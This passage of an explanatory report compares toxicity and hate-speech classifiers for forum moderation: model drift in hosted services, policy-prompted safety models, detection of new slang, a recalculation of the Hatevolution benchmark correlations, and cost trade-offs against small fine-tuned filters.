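In the last row, the service became about a third more lenient, which alone would have lowered the share of new posts it flagged from 6% to 4%. The share stayed at 6%, so the new posts were probably worse than those in March.

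The control set should contain several hundred human-labeled posts about each group, because an update can raise the false positive rate for one group and lower it for another while leaving the overall share of posts flagged unchanged. The control set also ages and can't show how well the service handles words that appeared after its posts were written, so the operator still needs labels for some newer posts.

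Running a second model whose version never changes on all new posts also helps, even if that model is mediocre. If the two models' scores drift apart on both the new posts and the control posts, the hosted model has changed.

A forum that still uses Perspective should score its control set and labelled posts before the end of December 2026, because Perspective will be unavailable after that. It can then run the replacement on the same posts and use the labels to choose a new threshold. It shouldn't reuse the old threshold, because a score of 0.7 from another classifier doesn't mean the same thing. Researchers who need old Perspective scores for comparison can use those that Hartmann and colleagues have released for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets.

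Another hosted service can cause the same problem. Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI's moderation service has a fixed list of 13 categories and a model name ending in "latest", so the model may change while the name stays the same. Users can download and keep Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, but it covers only seven languages. It was also trained on Jigsaw's competition data, so it shares much of Perspective's definition of toxicity.

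### Writing the rule instead of labelling examples

A fine-tuned filter learns a forum's rules only from thousands of labelled posts, and many of those labels become wrong when the operator adds age to the list of protected groups. With a prompted model, the operator adds the word "age" to the policy, and the model applies the new rule to the next post about whether people over seventy should vote.

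OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, that classify text according to a policy given in the prompt. Each model reasons about how the policy applies to the text, then gives a verdict. The operator can download the models and keep the version fixed. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) lists them and Mistral's smaller Shieldstral as models trained specifically for this task. OpenAI has since published ready-made policies, such as a set for protecting teenagers (2026).

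OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test with several policies in one prompt. The larger model was right on 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 and 32.5% for the general model it was built from. An answer counted only if it was right under every policy, so these figures understate how often the models were right on any single policy. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven unrelated policies would get all seven right on only 48% of texts. On two public test sets with a single verdict per text, the larger model had F1 scores of 82.9 and 79.3, compared with 79.8 and 81.0 for GPT-5.

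OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the models, and that the models are too slow and expensive to run on everything a large platform receives. The models' written reasoning is useful for learning why a post was flagged, but OpenAI warns that it can contain invented content that does not match the policy.

### How much detail the policy needs

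*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, many with images. Three authors labelled the posts using Bluesky's categories. On 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 60 with the full policy of about 3,000 words, the open model Gemma 4 had 52, and GPT-5.6 had 41. Everything Bluesky's own moderation flagged was unsafe, but it caught only 12% of the unsafe posts, so its F1 was 22.

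Only 27 of the random posts (2.7%) were unsafe, so a recall of 67% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points and the ranking of the models is uncertain. Bluesky's system combines automatic labels with human moderators and is not a classifier fine-tuned on comparable labels, so the result doesn't show that prompting beats fine-tuning. It does show that prompted models can find many unsafe posts that a real platform misses.

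When the policy in the prompt contained only short definitions of each category, the models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the share they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. An operator who tests a model with a one-line prompt such as "flag hate speech" will therefore probably underestimate how well it can perform.

Training a model for safety work did not guarantee better results. Shieldstral flagged 34% of the random posts and had an F1 of 13, while the general Mistral model it was built from had an F1 of 35 with the same policy. Llama Guard, which was trained on a fixed list of harms, also did worse than its general counterpart, even with Bluesky's policy in the prompt. The test did not include gpt-oss-safeguard, a text-only model.

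Majumdar and colleagues did not test what happens when a platform changes its policy, although handling such changes is the main attraction of this approach. The operator can check this by running the same 500 posts under the old and new policies. If the new policy only adds age, the verdicts on posts about religion should stay the same.

### New slang after the training cutoff

A new policy doesn't update the model's knowledge of slang and events, which ends with its training text and often, in effect, before the stated cutoff. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *New Terms, New Toxicity*, tested this with Chinese terms that look harmless but have become insulting or refer to something offensive, such as "Android" for a person of low status. They collected 974 terms, used 484 for training, and tested on sentences with the other 490. They also included 134 sentences in which new terms were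 harmless.

| System | Toxic sentences caught |
|---|---|
| Perspective | 5.9% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned and with web search | 92.9% |

Cui and colleagues emphasise that a small model with web search can beat much larger ones, though most of its improvement came from fine-tuning on about 1,600 examples, which raised detection from 62.1% to 87.6%. Search added another 5 points overall. For terms the original model had not known, it raised detection from 85.2% to 94.1%.

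Search also improved the model's explanations for its verdicts. One term comes from a television gala in February 2024 and mocks people who scheme against the common interest. The prompted model's training text ended in October 2023, so it made up a meaning and judged the sentence containing the term harmless. The version with search found the right meaning.

The test favours search, because Cui and colleagues kept only terms whose offensive meaning appeared in the first few Google results. A word that members of a forum invented last week may not have a page explaining it yet. For such words, the operator can use the test in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026), which replaces slang in tweets with made-up words. These words aren't in any model's training data, so a model has to work out their meaning from the rest of the post.

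Adding retrieved text to the prompt can also make classification worse. Majumdar and colleagues gave their models the moderated posts most similar to the one under review. The models then flagged too many posts, particularly as rude, and did worse than with a fixed set of typical examples.

### Twenty models and changing hate speech

*Hatevolution*, by Di Bonaventura and colleagues, examines whether a model that does well on a standard hate-speech test also copes with changing language. They ran 20 models, including GPT-4o, Perspective and several small open models, without training any of them on the test data. They asked the language models only whether a text was "respectful" or "toxic".

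Di Bonaventura and colleagues' first experiment used 3,000 English Reddit posts from a Singaporean dataset, dated from 2017 to 2022. They calculated macro F1 for each year, and GPT-4o had the highest average across the years, 70.8. Over that period, most models' F1 fell on hateful posts and rose on harmless ones. The researchers suggest that the models relied on older associations and missed newer forms of hate.

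Label shift is a simpler explanation for much of this. The smallest version of the model FLAN-T5 called every post harmless, yet its F1 on harmless posts rose from 67 to 83. If a share p of posts is harmless, a classifier that never flags anything has an F1 of 2p / (1 + p) on them. The hateful share must therefore have fallen from about 50% to 29%. With these shares, recall and the false positive rate can be estimated from each model's F1 scores:

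| Model, 2017 → 2022 | F1, hateful | F1, harmless | Estimated recall | Estimated false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76 → 60 | 74 → 74 | 81% → 81% | 31% → 36% |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 75 → 56 | 76 → 76 | 74% → 66% | 23% → 30% |
| Perspective | 49 → 44 | 72 → 84 | 35% → 34% | 8% → 8% |
| mT0-large | 50 → 38 | 55 → 63 | 49% → 49% | 44% → 44% |

Di Bonaventura and colleagues use mT0-large to illustrate the decline, but that model appears to have made the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates in both years. GPT-4o caught as much hate in 2022 as in 2017 and raised somewhat more false alarms. FLAN-T5-xl did get worse, catching less hate and raising more false alarms. Most of the posts are also older than the models' training cutoffs, so the experiment provides little evidence about how models handle slang that was absent from their training data.

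The second experiment used 341 pairs of sentences that were identical except that one contained a neologism from 2020 to 2023 and the other an ordinary word or phrase in its place. Three of the researchers labelled the sentences as hateful or not. Both sentences in a pair should get the same label, so when a model labels them differently, the neologism caused the change. Six of the 20 models gave different labels in more than 10% of pairs. The rate was 14.9% for GPT-3.5, 9.4% for GPT-4o and 2.9% for Perspective. Perspective also had the highest macro F1, 70.7, compared with 66.4 for GPT-4o.

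A low rate of changed verdicts doesn't show that a model is accurate, because a model that always gives the same answer never changes its verdict. OpenAI's moderation service had a rate of zero because it labelled every sentence non-hateful. Its macro F1 of 48.4 implies that only about 6% of the sentences were hateful, so the experiment mostly tests whether new words cause false alarms. Perspective's good result therefore doesn't conflict with its failure on the toxic slang studied by Cui and colleagues.

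Di Bonaventura and colleagues then compared the models' rankings in these experiments with their rankings on four static benchmarks, which are test sets that never change. They report correlations that are mostly negative and conclude that static benchmarks are unreliable guides to performance on changing language. But the published correlations don't match the scores in the paper's own tables. Ranking the 20 models by those macro F1 scores gives quite different results:

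| Static benchmark | Changing posts: published | Changing posts: recalculated | New words: published | New words: recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | −0.27 | 0.70 | −0.07 | 0.66 |
| Dynabench | −0.15 | 0.70 | −0.31 | 0.65 |
| HateXplain | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.19 | 0.68 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | −0.28 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.57 |

Even the published figures do not establish a negative relationship, because all their 90% confidence intervals include zero. The recalculated figures show that models which do well on static tests generally do well on changing language too, although the two rankings agree less about the best models. For example, a version of RoBERTa trained on several rounds of deliberately difficult examples came first on HateCheck but ninth on the Reddit posts, where GPT-4o came first. A static benchmark is good enough to rule out bad models, but the operator should choose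 among the good ones by testing them on recent posts from the forum.

### Compared with a small fine-tuned filter

On ordinary test sets, a small classifier can come close to much larger models. In *PersonaHate*, a DeBERTa-v3 classifier with 184 million parameters had an average F1 of 77.5 over four benchmarks, 1.1 points below Claude Opus 4.6. The best of the large open models, with 70 billion parameters, scored 81.1. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) cites an earlier comparison on 16 datasets in which small fine-tuned models beat prompted ones on most tasks. Current models are much stronger than those in that comparison, but OpenAI's own warning about classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labels supports the same finding.

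A forum with few labels may do better with a prompted model. In the OpenAssistant test on later cooking-show tweets, a model without any task labels beat a fine-tuned one when the subject changed. The choice of model matters, though. On the Persian tweets from 2013, Bokaei and colleagues measured an F1 of 34 for prompted versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 3, 26 points below GPT-5.

The small filter is cheaper to run. With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 cost up to $49 for Majumdar and colleagues' 4,000 posts, or about 1.2 cents each. At that rate, a forum with 10,000 similar posts a day would pay about $45,000 a year, though posts without images would cost less. Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts with images per minute, or 70,000 per day, so the 10,000-post forum could run its own copy on suitable hardware.

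Prompted models are also less consistent than their fluent explanations make them seem. When Majumdar and colleagues changed how much of the policy a model received, between 95% and 96% of its verdicts stayed the same. But if the forum's filter flags 6.5% of posts, a change in 4% of all verdicts would be large by comparison. Different models usually agreed, but where Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 disagreed, two human judges often could not agree on which was right.

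Giving a model a written rule does not ensure that it applies the rule equally across groups, as Wang and Song found for hatred of women. Debevc and colleagues asked eight open models to detect hate speech aimed at ten groups, and the average AUC ranged from 0.69 for LGBTQ+ people to 0.57 for women. Both figures are low, but the models were fairly small and the prompt was simple. No published study seems to have tracked the error gaps between groups for prompted and fine-tuned classifiers on the same posts over several years, so the operator has to count errors by group for either kind.

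A small classifier and a prompted model can also work together. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select content for its slower reasoning model. If the forum's filter sent the 10% of posts with the highest scores to a prompted model, the yearly bill in the example would fall from $45,000 to $4,500. However, the old filter may give a low score to an attack in new slang, which would then never reach the better model. The operator can reduce this risk by also sending a random 1% of the remaining posts and every post that contains a newly common word, such as Larkfield in 2023.
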